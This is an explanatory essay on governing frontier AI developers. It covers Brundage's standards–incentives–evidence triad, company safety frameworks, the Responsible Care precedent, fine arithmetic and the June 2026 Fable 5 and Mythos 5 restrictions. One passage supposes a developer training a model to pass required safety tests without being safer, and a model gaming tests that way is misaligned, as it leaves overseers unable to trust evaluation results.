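# Standards, Incentives and Evidence in Governing Frontier AI Developers

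## The three levers and where the scheme comes from

The frontier AI governance triad is a way to think about how society can oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Miles Brundage summarized it in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, which he published in his newsletter on 19 June 2025. He wrote that governing frontier AI takes "standards for safety and security", incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and "evidence that the standards are being followed".

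Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He complains that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants outsiders to audit the leading developers, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported. He therefore has a professional stake in the evidence part of his scheme.

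The scheme concerns frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Lawmakers make this definition more precise with numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties fall on developers whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Legislators single out so few companies because the harm they fear is so large. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which contains the statutory text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

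The computing figure has been in circulation since at least 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators could start by looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation. They gave 10^26 operations as a level that they estimated no model had yet reached. Brundage gives no threshold in his post and treats identifying the leading developers as a separate problem.

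### What the three words mean

Brundage uses "standard" to mean an agreed statement of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable systems, detailed enough to act on. He wants standards to be precise where developers need to know in advance what they must do and flexible where precision would get in the way, and he wants experts to keep adjusting both.

Brundage's sense of "standard" is wider than the engineer's. A technical standard usually comes from a standards-setting organisation, but Brundage thinks an industry may share a standard that no such organisation has codified, perhaps because the matter is hard to word exactly. An organisation may also codify a document that sits behind a paywall and that few people read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, draws a similar distinction. In *Towards technical best practice for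 frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it does not wish to mandate requirements. In Brundage's sense, such best practice can already be a standard, provided it is detailed enough and the parties agree on it.

Brundage never formally defines an incentive, but his examples make clear that he means any consequence, from government or the market, that rewards developers for following a standard or penalizes them for breaking it. Fines are one example. Governments and companies can refuse to buy from developers that fall short, investors can look into safety before making a large investment or loan, and insurers can charge careful developers less. Published scorecards can help consumers choose. Governments can also attach conditions to importing restricted goods such as high-end chips.

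He would like several of these sources of pressure to operate at once, partly because of the risk of capture, in which a standard-setter, regulator or auditor comes to serve those it oversees. A developer that has captured one source still faces the others. Companies also fear different things, and one that is indifferent to its insurance premium may care a great deal about lawsuits. He also sees a use for some disagreement among the sources. For example, a law can hold everyone to a minimum while an insurer rewards those who go beyond it.

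Evidence is information that lets outsiders judge whether a developer's claims are true and whether it follows the standards. It can come from the developer's own disclosures, from external assessment (anything from tests of the public product to an audit of internal documents), and from employees who report wrongdoing. If the law protects whistleblowers well, employees' silence is also a modest reason to think that nothing flagrant is wrong, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from that silence when employees risk their careers by speaking.

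Brundage would like developers to assemble all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. He adds that the case for a single system could be part of a larger one for the whole organisation. That second idea has since become central to his work. In a conversation on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's argument for shifting attention from individual models to the organisations that build them.

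The three levers are easiest to see together in food safety. A regulator limits the lead in baby food, and a producer that exceeds the limit pays a fine. An inspector sends jars from the factory to a laboratory for testing. The inspector needs the limit to know how much lead is too much, and the regulator needs the laboratory result to justify a fine. The producer has little reason to let the inspector in unless it is penalized for refusing.

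Brundage cites limits on contaminants in food as an example of a well-established standard. He and more than 30 co-authors later compared AI with consumer products, corporate financial statements and food supply chains, and concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge AI developers' safety and security claims (Brundage 2026).

The parallel makes inspecting AI developers look easier than it is, because chemists know how to measure lead. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no robust and comprehensive set of methods for evaluating the dangerous capabilities that a frontier standard would have to address. Methods have improved since, but so have the models, and AISI's view in October 2026 was that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk. An inspector may therefore have full access to an AI developer and still lack a dependable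 test for dangerous capabilities.

### What Brundage claims and what he leaves out

Brundage claims only that if all three levers work, developers know what is expected of them and have a reason to do it, and everyone else, including rival developers, can check. A company that suspects its competitors of cutting corners has a motive to do the same, and he believes that this is already happening. Evidence that reassures a company about its rivals may therefore discourage it from cutting corners, partly serving the purpose of a fine.

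He also recommends using the triad for description. The EU's arrangements, for example, divide into fines under the AI Act, standards in a code of practice, and an unsettled debate about what evidence outside assessors should supply. Entrepreneurs, executives and officials can use the same division to see where their effort would help most.

He calls the scheme neither exhaustive nor a full prescription, and names four things it omits: technical methods for making AI safe and secure, society's resilience to misuse and accidents, ways to identify the leading developers (such as tracking high-end computing hardware), and processes for sharing information about safety and security incidents.

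These omissions differ in kind. The whole scheme depends on technical methods, because a standard cannot usefully require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Resilience concerns what people other than the developers do. In an example from Anderljung and colleagues, a company that synthesises DNA screens its orders for dangerous sequences, which reduces the harm an AI model can do without any change in the developer's conduct.

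Hardware tracking and incident sharing are much closer to the triad. Both produce information about developers, so both could reasonably be classed as evidence. In this case, Brundage seems to have drawn the boundary for convenience, and other writers draw it elsewhere.

On incentives, he wants the US Congress to pass a law that fines developers for violating a specific set of safety and security standards. He prefers this to a patchwork of state laws or relying on the EU to write the rules for American companies. The same law should also reward honest reporting of mistakes, because a developer that expects a fine for every error it admits will admit fewer of them.

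But he says explicitly that a reader can accept the triad and reject the fines. Somebody who distrusts regulators may prefer government rewards to penalties, or private pressure to either. Brundage himself sees promise in private pressure. In an interview reported by The Decoder, he remarked that "insurance moves fast" and argued that insurers and large business customers could push developers towards audits without a government mandate.

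This openness makes the triad easy to agree with, which helps when it serves as a shared vocabulary but is a weakness in a policy programme. Two people can endorse it and still disagree about most of the questions a bill has to settle: who writes the standard, how large the penalty should be and who gets to see the evidence.

### Two other schemes in three parts

Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including Brundage, had divided the problem in a similar way two years earlier, though their paper cautions that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim in it. They named three building blocks for regulation: processes for setting standards, registration and reporting requirements that give regulators visibility into frontier development, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. The first corresponds closely to Brundage's standards. Visibility corresponds roughly to evidence, and compliance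 mechanisms roughly to incentives.

In the 2023 paper, regulators need visibility first to understand the technology well enough to choose sensible targets and write sensible rules, and later to catch violations. Brundage's evidence is for the public and competitors as well as regulators, and has the narrower purpose of showing whether developers' claims hold up. The 2023 scheme also uses registration to identify developers, a task that Brundage leaves outside his scheme.

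The difference over compliance is more fundamental. Anderljung and colleagues include licensing among their options, under which a developer would need the government's permission to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to develop one. A company facing a fine can weigh the cost and go ahead, but a company that needs a licence can't go ahead until it has shown that it meets the standard. Calling the prospect of a licence an incentive obscures the government's power to stop the activity. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought that it could excessively burden the developers of 2023.

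They were also less neutral than Brundage about the role of the state. They thought voluntary certification might help but would probably be insufficient without government intervention. Because premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, they wanted early investment in standards and evaluation methods, with stricter enforcement to follow when conditions warranted it. Brundage's triad has no such sequence. The 2023 paper is also blunter than his post about how the parts depend on each other: "All administrative enforcement measures depend on adequate information."

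Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a different division in August 2026. Its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, divides governance into standards, assurance and transparency. It would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have either used at least 10^26 operations to train a model or begun such a training run.

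Under the standards function, a federal regulator sets minimum requirements for each developer's frontier safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. The regulator can raise these minimums but cannot lower them below a level already set. Assurance means that government examiners check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Transparency here means specifically that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and report any material change within four business days.

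In Brundage's terms, ARI has one function for standards, two for evidence and none specifically for incentives. It does include penalties for developers, which Congress would authorise by statute, but lists them among the government's tasks under standards. ARI also wants a power, more like a licence than a fine, to halt dangerous work in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

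The choice of headings has some effect on what people argue about. Outside assessment became popular with the industry in 2026, and a scheme that gives most of its space to evidence can make such assessment look like the most important part. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects to that emphasis. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". With a separate heading for incentives, readers at least have to ask what those tools are.

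ARI's division has its own advantage, because the regulator would use its quarterly reports to find out whether a standard still fits the technology. The reports exist because automated research could speed up progress until models change too fast for any fixed cycle of reviewing standards. Brundage says that standards should change over time, but his definition of evidence covers only whether a developer obeys them. Such evidence could prove that a developer complies perfectly with a standard that no longer protects anyone.

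### An older idea about control

The basic pattern is much older than frontier AI. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black 2002) describes an approach that the political scientist Christopher Hood brought to the study of regulation from cybernetics, the general theory of control. On this account, controlling a system means keeping it within a preferred range of its possible states. This requires the ability to set standards, gather information and modify behaviour, and there is no control if any of the three is missing. Brundage does not mention this literature, so the similarity does not prove that his scheme derives from it, but it does suggest that his three levers are more than an arbitrary list.

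Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, found the approach useful but too demanding as a definition, because it assumes that each ability is effective, which is often in doubt in practice. She preferred to define regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others, which may involve the three mechanisms and may fail. Her definition does not require the attempt to come from a government, so it can include the insurers and customers on Brundage's list.

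Her caution also applies to AI. A law may contain all three levers on paper while one of them is too weak to have any effect. The table below covers the simpler case, in which one lever is absent and the other two work as well as they can without it.

| Missing lever | What is left |
|---|---|
| Standards | Rewards, penalties and information, but no agreed line between safe enough and unsafe |
| Incentives | A clear line and a record of who crosses it, at no cost to those who do |
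| Evidence | A clear line and a penalty for crossing it, but no reliable way to tell who has |

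## How safety standards for frontier developers are written

Frontier developers wrote most of the detailed safety standards they now follow. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed the idea of a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies committed to similar policies (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024).

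### The parts of a standard

Whoever writes a complete standard has to name a risk, set a threshold, choose a test, and state the safeguard that a developer must apply once a model passes the threshold. They also have to say who decides and when to revise the text. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) examines how five companies handle these steps by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with risk-management standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. The paper covers these five because their frameworks were among the oldest and most established.

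Developers usually start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks, typically including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI lists a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, instead sets out a procedure for finding risks, which includes asking how reliable the available information is. A fixed list is quicker to use, but it can omit dangers that nobody at the company thought of. OpenAI's measurability requirement can also exclude the least understood dangers, because they are often the hardest to measure.

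OpenAI also considers marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The choice of baseline matters because if it includes rivals' models already on sale, one careless release makes every later release look safer.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Meta rates a model "high" if it gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario, and "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned use. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a self-published policy paper, Ayobami (2025) objects that such phrases are too subjective and proposes defining each level by tasks that a tester can watch a model perform. On the paper's autonomy scale, a model reaches level 2 if it sets up the cloud infrastructure for a standard web application without step-by-step guidance, and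 level 3 if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

His examples are easier to check than Meta's phrases, but he also wants regulators to count any unlisted task "of equal complexity or safety consequence", and someone has to judge which tasks qualify.

The companies' thresholds also differ. According to Ayobami, Meta requires safeguards only when a model has every capability that a threat scenario calls for, while OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some of them. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at one company and safe at another.

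Some older industries set the threshold as a number. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI developers mostly describe scenarios in words, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they rarely connect these scenarios to the likelihood or severity of harm. An outsider can't tell whether the top level for cyberattacks is as bad as the top level for biological weapons. But aviation has a long record of flights and failures to calculate from, and an AI developer that published a similar figure today would mostly be guessing.

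Developers check for dangerous abilities mainly through model evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks that would reveal such abilities. Anthropic and Microsoft begin with a preliminary check and run a fuller one if they see warning signs. The difficult part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or further training. A tester who does this badly can record a low score for a dangerous model. Even a well-run test measures only ability, and developers seldom explain how they estimate harm from the score.

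Meta links its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. In the version of its policy that Ziosi and colleagues read, Anthropic matched each threshold with a set of security and deployment measures. Under ISO and IEC's guide to safety standards, organisations should assess a risk before and after they add safeguards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. Microsoft makes both assessments, but few other developers do.

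Ayobami wants stricter consequences. If a developer expects a model to reach his highest level before the next round of tests, and has no adequate safeguard ready, it should stop developing the model until it has one. He thinks it is not enough for a company to say it "may pause development if necessary".

Company insiders decide whether safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made this decision and shared their plans with the board. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which a committee of the board oversees. The formal standards also make top management responsible for managing risk, but they assign oversight to a separate body. They also require enough staff and money for the work. Most developers are vague about this.

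ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC can take three to twelve, which is very slow for frontier AI. A developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, and this is the main practical advantage of frameworks over formal standards. But the developer can also use that freedom to loosen a commitment that has become inconvenient.

### Principles and rules

An author can word any of these parts loosely or tightly. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", to rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour.

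Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's protections, for a small fraction of what the training cost. The table gives three hypothetical ways to word a duty to protect the weights.

| Wording | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: keep model weights secure against theft | It covers attacks that nobody has foreseen, and the developer can choose the best defence | The developer and the regulator may disagree about what "secure" means, and settling the matter takes time and expertise |
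| Process duty: identify likely thieves, choose defences against each, hire outsiders to test them every year and report the results | An inspector can check that each step took place, and the defences can change with the threat | A developer can complete every step and still have weak defences |
| Measurable rule: give no more than 50 people access to the weights, and require each to use a hardware key | Developers know in advance what they must do, and an inspector can check it cheaply | It does nothing about an attack that needs no employee's account, and 50 may be the wrong number |

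Companies can also game rules. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests, so cars that exceeded the limit on the road still passed in the laboratory. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a required test without making it any safer.

A principle is harder to game than a specific rule, but it gives the developer much more say in what counts as compliance. If the regulator can't see what the developer does or can't judge whether it is adequate, the developer ends up judging its own compliance.

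Schuett and colleagues think the right degree of precision varies from one requirement to another. They would make security controls moderately specific, since attacks on AI systems are still poorly understood, but national security experts have long defended secrets against foreign states and have drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines. They would keep duties to test for dangerous capabilities abstract, because the best way to elicit a model's abilities can differ from model to model, and its developers usually know most about how to do so. Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly which information to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

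Schuett and colleagues advise governments to start with principles, supervise developers closely, and move towards rules as good practice becomes clearer. Their case rests largely on the claim that officials who do not know enough to write a good rule may still know enough to tell whether a company's practice is adequate. This is plausible, since it is generally easier to criticise a security plan than to write one. But it requires officials with expertise and access, so a government that adopted the principles without the supervision would benefit least from the proposal. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

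They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but admit they do not know whether this favours strict rules or broad principles. A company with bad incentives might interpret a principle in its own favour, which is a reason for strict rules, but it might also treat rules as boxes to tick and look for loopholes.

American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction. They began with detailed rules for power plants, then shifted towards principles from the 1990s because the rules had burdened operators without preventing major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, which is a good reason not to follow the same order.

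This advice dates from 2024, when safety practices for frontier AI were very new. AISI has since concluded that several of these practices lag behind capabilities, so at least part of the case for starting with principles remains.

### Who else writes standards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, tries to identify what the company frameworks have in common. In 2024 it found that they increasingly shared a broad structure but often differed in their terms, processes and implementation.

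Formal standards bodies work by consensus among many parties. Besides ISO and IEC, they include the European organisations CEN and CENELEC, which have been drafting standards on AI risk management to support the EU's AI Act. Following such standards is voluntary, but EU law presumes that companies that do so have met the legal requirements the standards cover. This gives companies a strong reason to comply, and it makes the membership of the drafting committee important. Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the drafting to the regulator if industry dominates the committee. A regulator can also keep the power to decide whether following a voluntary standard satisfies its regulations.

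Governments write standards as well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Britain's science department listed nine safety practices for frontier developers before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that company frameworks and formal standards have complementary strengths, and they want future standards to combine them. The formal standards are more systematic and have been used for decades in fields such as medical devices. But they were not written with frontier AI in mind, and the general ones do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, as some developers' frameworks do. The formal standards also rarely mention testing by outsiders, which OpenAI includes in its framework.

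The recommendations are sensible, but they are based on a comparison of documents. The study did not measure whether the five companies do what they have written, or whether adopting the ISO vocabulary would make a company safer. Evidence about behaviour has to come from an industry that has had a voluntary standard for longer.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association therefore required all its members to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

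The association told members which activities to carry out but let them choose the targets. For example, it asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

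*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. It used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. The sample contained 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year, and calculated:

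relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A facility with a positive result is dirtier than similar facilities. King and Lenox averaged the results for each firm, giving larger facilities more weight, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Such firms may have wanted the programme's good reputation to shield them from criticism, or they may have had the most to learn from it. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They therefore did not claim that the programme made its members worse, though they found no evidence that it improved them.

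The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. But the programme's members improved no faster than they had before it began, and the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to the firms that stayed out.

The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions, and they do not cover worker accidents or the transport of chemicals. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care was both vague and unenforced, and the study can't separate how much each contributed to its failure. A precise limit on emissions might have worked better even without penalties.

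Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective-action problems in the Responsible Care programme. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that such problems arise because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

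King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators regulate themselves. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case, so operators knew that a bad assessment could close a plant. The nuclear industry was also easier to organise, because it had fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, so the nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging.

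The chemical industry later changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cited a federal report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise. He also argued that successful programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The redesign suggests that the industry accepted part of this argument, although it does not by itself prove that pollution fell faster.

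The 2000 study would be very hard to repeat for frontier AI. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. There is no comparable public record of how safe each AI developer's models and practices have been from year to year.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Unlike the chemical codes, frontier safety frameworks originally included a promise to pause development and deployment if the developer could not put the required safeguards in place. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers typically made this promise. Keeping it would probably cost a company racing its competitors more than any other commitment in the framework.

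Anthropic's policy already contained a limited exception before 2026. Ayobami found a footnote in version 2.1 under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or came close, without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new policy around documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

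The reasoning behind such a condition is that a developer that pauses alone falls behind, and a rival with weaker safeguards may build the same dangerous model anyway. Ayobami, writing about the earlier footnote in April 2025, granted that the position was understandable for a company under competitive pressure, and expected that cautious companies might have to give in to survive. But he argued that competing companies should never have the discretion to abandon vital safeguards, and he wanted governments to make the safeguards mandatory.

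Both sides have a point, but the new condition releases Anthropic from pausing when the race is close, which is when developers have the strongest motive to cut corners. If every leading developer adopted the same condition, none of them would pause in a close race, however dangerous the models became. A law that bound all of them would remove much of the competitive reason to continue, because a company that paused would not lose its place to the others, though it could still lose it to rivals the law didn't cover.

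## What makes a developer follow a standard

Regulators and several other parties can give a developer a reason to accept the burden of following a standard. The table groups Brundage's examples of these incentives by who applies them. It also includes the courts, which he mentions only in passing as a source of litigation risk.

| Who applies it | Reward or punishment | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
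| Government as regulator | Mostly punishment | It fines a developer for a breach, or blocks a release |
| Government as buyer | Both | It gives contracts to developers that meet the standard and turns the others away |
| Courts | Punishment | They make a developer that causes harm through carelessness compensate the victims |
| Business customers and consumers | Both | They prefer developers with good safety records, if they can find out who has one |
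| Insurers | Both | They charge careful developers less and may refuse to cover careless ones |
| Investors and lenders | Both | They look into safety before committing large sums, and can withhold the money |
| Suppliers of chips | Both | They sell advanced chips only to developers that meet certain conditions, usually set by a government |

Chip suppliers could apply the harshest sanction, because nobody can train a frontier model without advanced chips. But they are unlikely to withhold chips on their own initiative, since they earn money from every sale.

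Pressure from customers helps a safety standard only if the customers want what the standard requires, and they don't always want more caution. The US Department of Defense, a very large customer, penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare by designating the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

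### What it costs to wait

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy, described the commercial pressure on developers in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post on Hyperdimensional. He wrote that developers spend enormous sums on training a model and earn back a significant share in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. He says the post does not give OpenAI's view.

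Delaying a model's release shortens the most profitable part of its life. If that period lasted 26 weeks and rivals kept to their own schedules, four weeks of extra safety testing would shorten it by about 15%. Even a standard that delayed every developer equally would cost each of them some revenue.

Safeguards can also drive away a developer's customers after release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards on Fable 5, which it released that June. It had also begun to keep customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admitted that this had really hurt it with customers.

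### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, taking into account the chance of escaping it. The calculation is simplest for a risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome. Such a company treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million exactly like a certain loss of $10 million. It complies with a rule when:

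cost of compliance < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. For frontier AI it helps to split the chance of a penalty into two parts, because a regulator must first find out what a developer did and then prove that it broke the standard:

expected penalty = d × q × F

Here *d* is the chance that the regulator sees the conduct, *q* is the chance that it can then prove a breach, and *F* is the penalty. *d* depends on evidence, while *q* depends largely on how clear the standard is. A duty to keep model weights "secure" gives a lower *q* than a rule that no more than 50 people may have access to them. The split between *d* and *q* is an illustration that does not come from Becker, and the probabilities below are invented.

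Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $20 billion. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, so the largest possible fine would be $600 million. The table compares this with a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53, assuming the regulator always imposes the maximum.

| Chance of seeing the breach (*d*) | Chance of proving it (*q*) | Expected penalty if *F* is $600 million | Expected penalty if *F* is $1 million |
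|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $60 million | $100,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | $108 million | $180,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $270 million | $450,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $486 million | $810,000 |

Suppose that following the standard would delay a release by a week and cost the developer a week's revenue, about $385 million. If the evidence is weak and the standard is vague, the expected penalty for breaking it is $60 million, so the developer is much better off breaking it. For the same fine, the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the delay only if both the evidence improves and the standard becomes clearer.

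The $1 million fine would be too small to make the developer follow the standard, however clear the standard or strong the evidence. Even if the developer were certain to pay, it would earn the money back in about 26 minutes. A regulator could fine many separate violations, but it would need nearly 400 to match one week's revenue.

A full week's revenue is a high estimate of what a delay costs, because customers go on paying for older models and some of the missed sales come later. If the delay cost only a fifth as much, $77 million, the developer would still gain by breaking the rule in the weakest case, but improving either the standard or the evidence would be enough to make it comply. Regulators would therefore need a fair idea of what compliance costs, which only the developers have, to tell whether a fine was large enough.

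### Where the formula falls short

The formula suggests that raising fines could be a cheap way to deter developers. Inspectors are expensive, while a legislature can raise a fine by changing a number in a law. If the regulator has only a 10% chance of seeing and proving a breach, a fine of more than $3.85 billion, about 19% of the developer's annual turnover, would still outweigh the week's revenue. If the chance fell to 1%, the fine would have to exceed $38.5 billion, or nearly two years' turnover.

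Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could cause more harm than it can pay for, because other people bear the losses beyond its assets. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Fines have the same limit. A company with $30 billion loses no more from a fine of $80 billion than from one of $40 billion.

This limit could matter even for the largest developers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, but a company cannot pay fines with its valuation, and investors would probably cut that valuation sharply after a catastrophe, just when the fines and lawsuits arrived. Smaller developers would reach the limit much sooner. Very large fines may also lower *q*, since a judge may want stronger proof before ruining a company.

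Companies also do some things without the threat of a fine. Anthropic reports that in the month before it released Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Its motives were probably mixed, because a dangerous release would have damaged its reputation and invited regulation. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of conviction, because it stood by that refusal even though this hurt the company considerably.

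Neither reputation nor conviction is a dependable substitute for penalties. The chemical companies in Responsible Care wanted a better reputation too, yet King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made them cleaner. A company's reputation suffers only if outsiders learn what it did, so reputational pressure, like fines, depends on evidence. Conviction can work without outside evidence, but competition can weaken it, as the history of Anthropic's pledge to pause suggests.

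The formula also leaves out how one decision affects later ones. A developer releases several models a year and deals with the same officials each time. Suppose a regulator watches past offenders more closely, so that a developer caught once faces a *d* of 0.9 instead of 0.2 at its next release. With a *q* of 0.5 and the $600 million fine, the expected penalty for a second breach rises from $60 million to $270 million. The developer may then comply the first time to avoid the closer supervision.

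Finally, the formula assumes that a developer that complies pays nothing. If regulators sometimes punish compliant developers as well, the reason to comply is only the difference between two expected penalties:

(chance of a penalty after a breach − chance of a penalty after compliance) × F

A penalty gives a developer no incentive to follow a standard, however large the penalty is, if the developer is just as likely to be penalized when it complies as when it doesn't. This can happen when nobody has defined compliance.

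### The release restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government gave developers a very strong incentive without a published standard. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of classified tests. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

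A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company says it tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private organisations in the weeks before the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that US officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the planned release.

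On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

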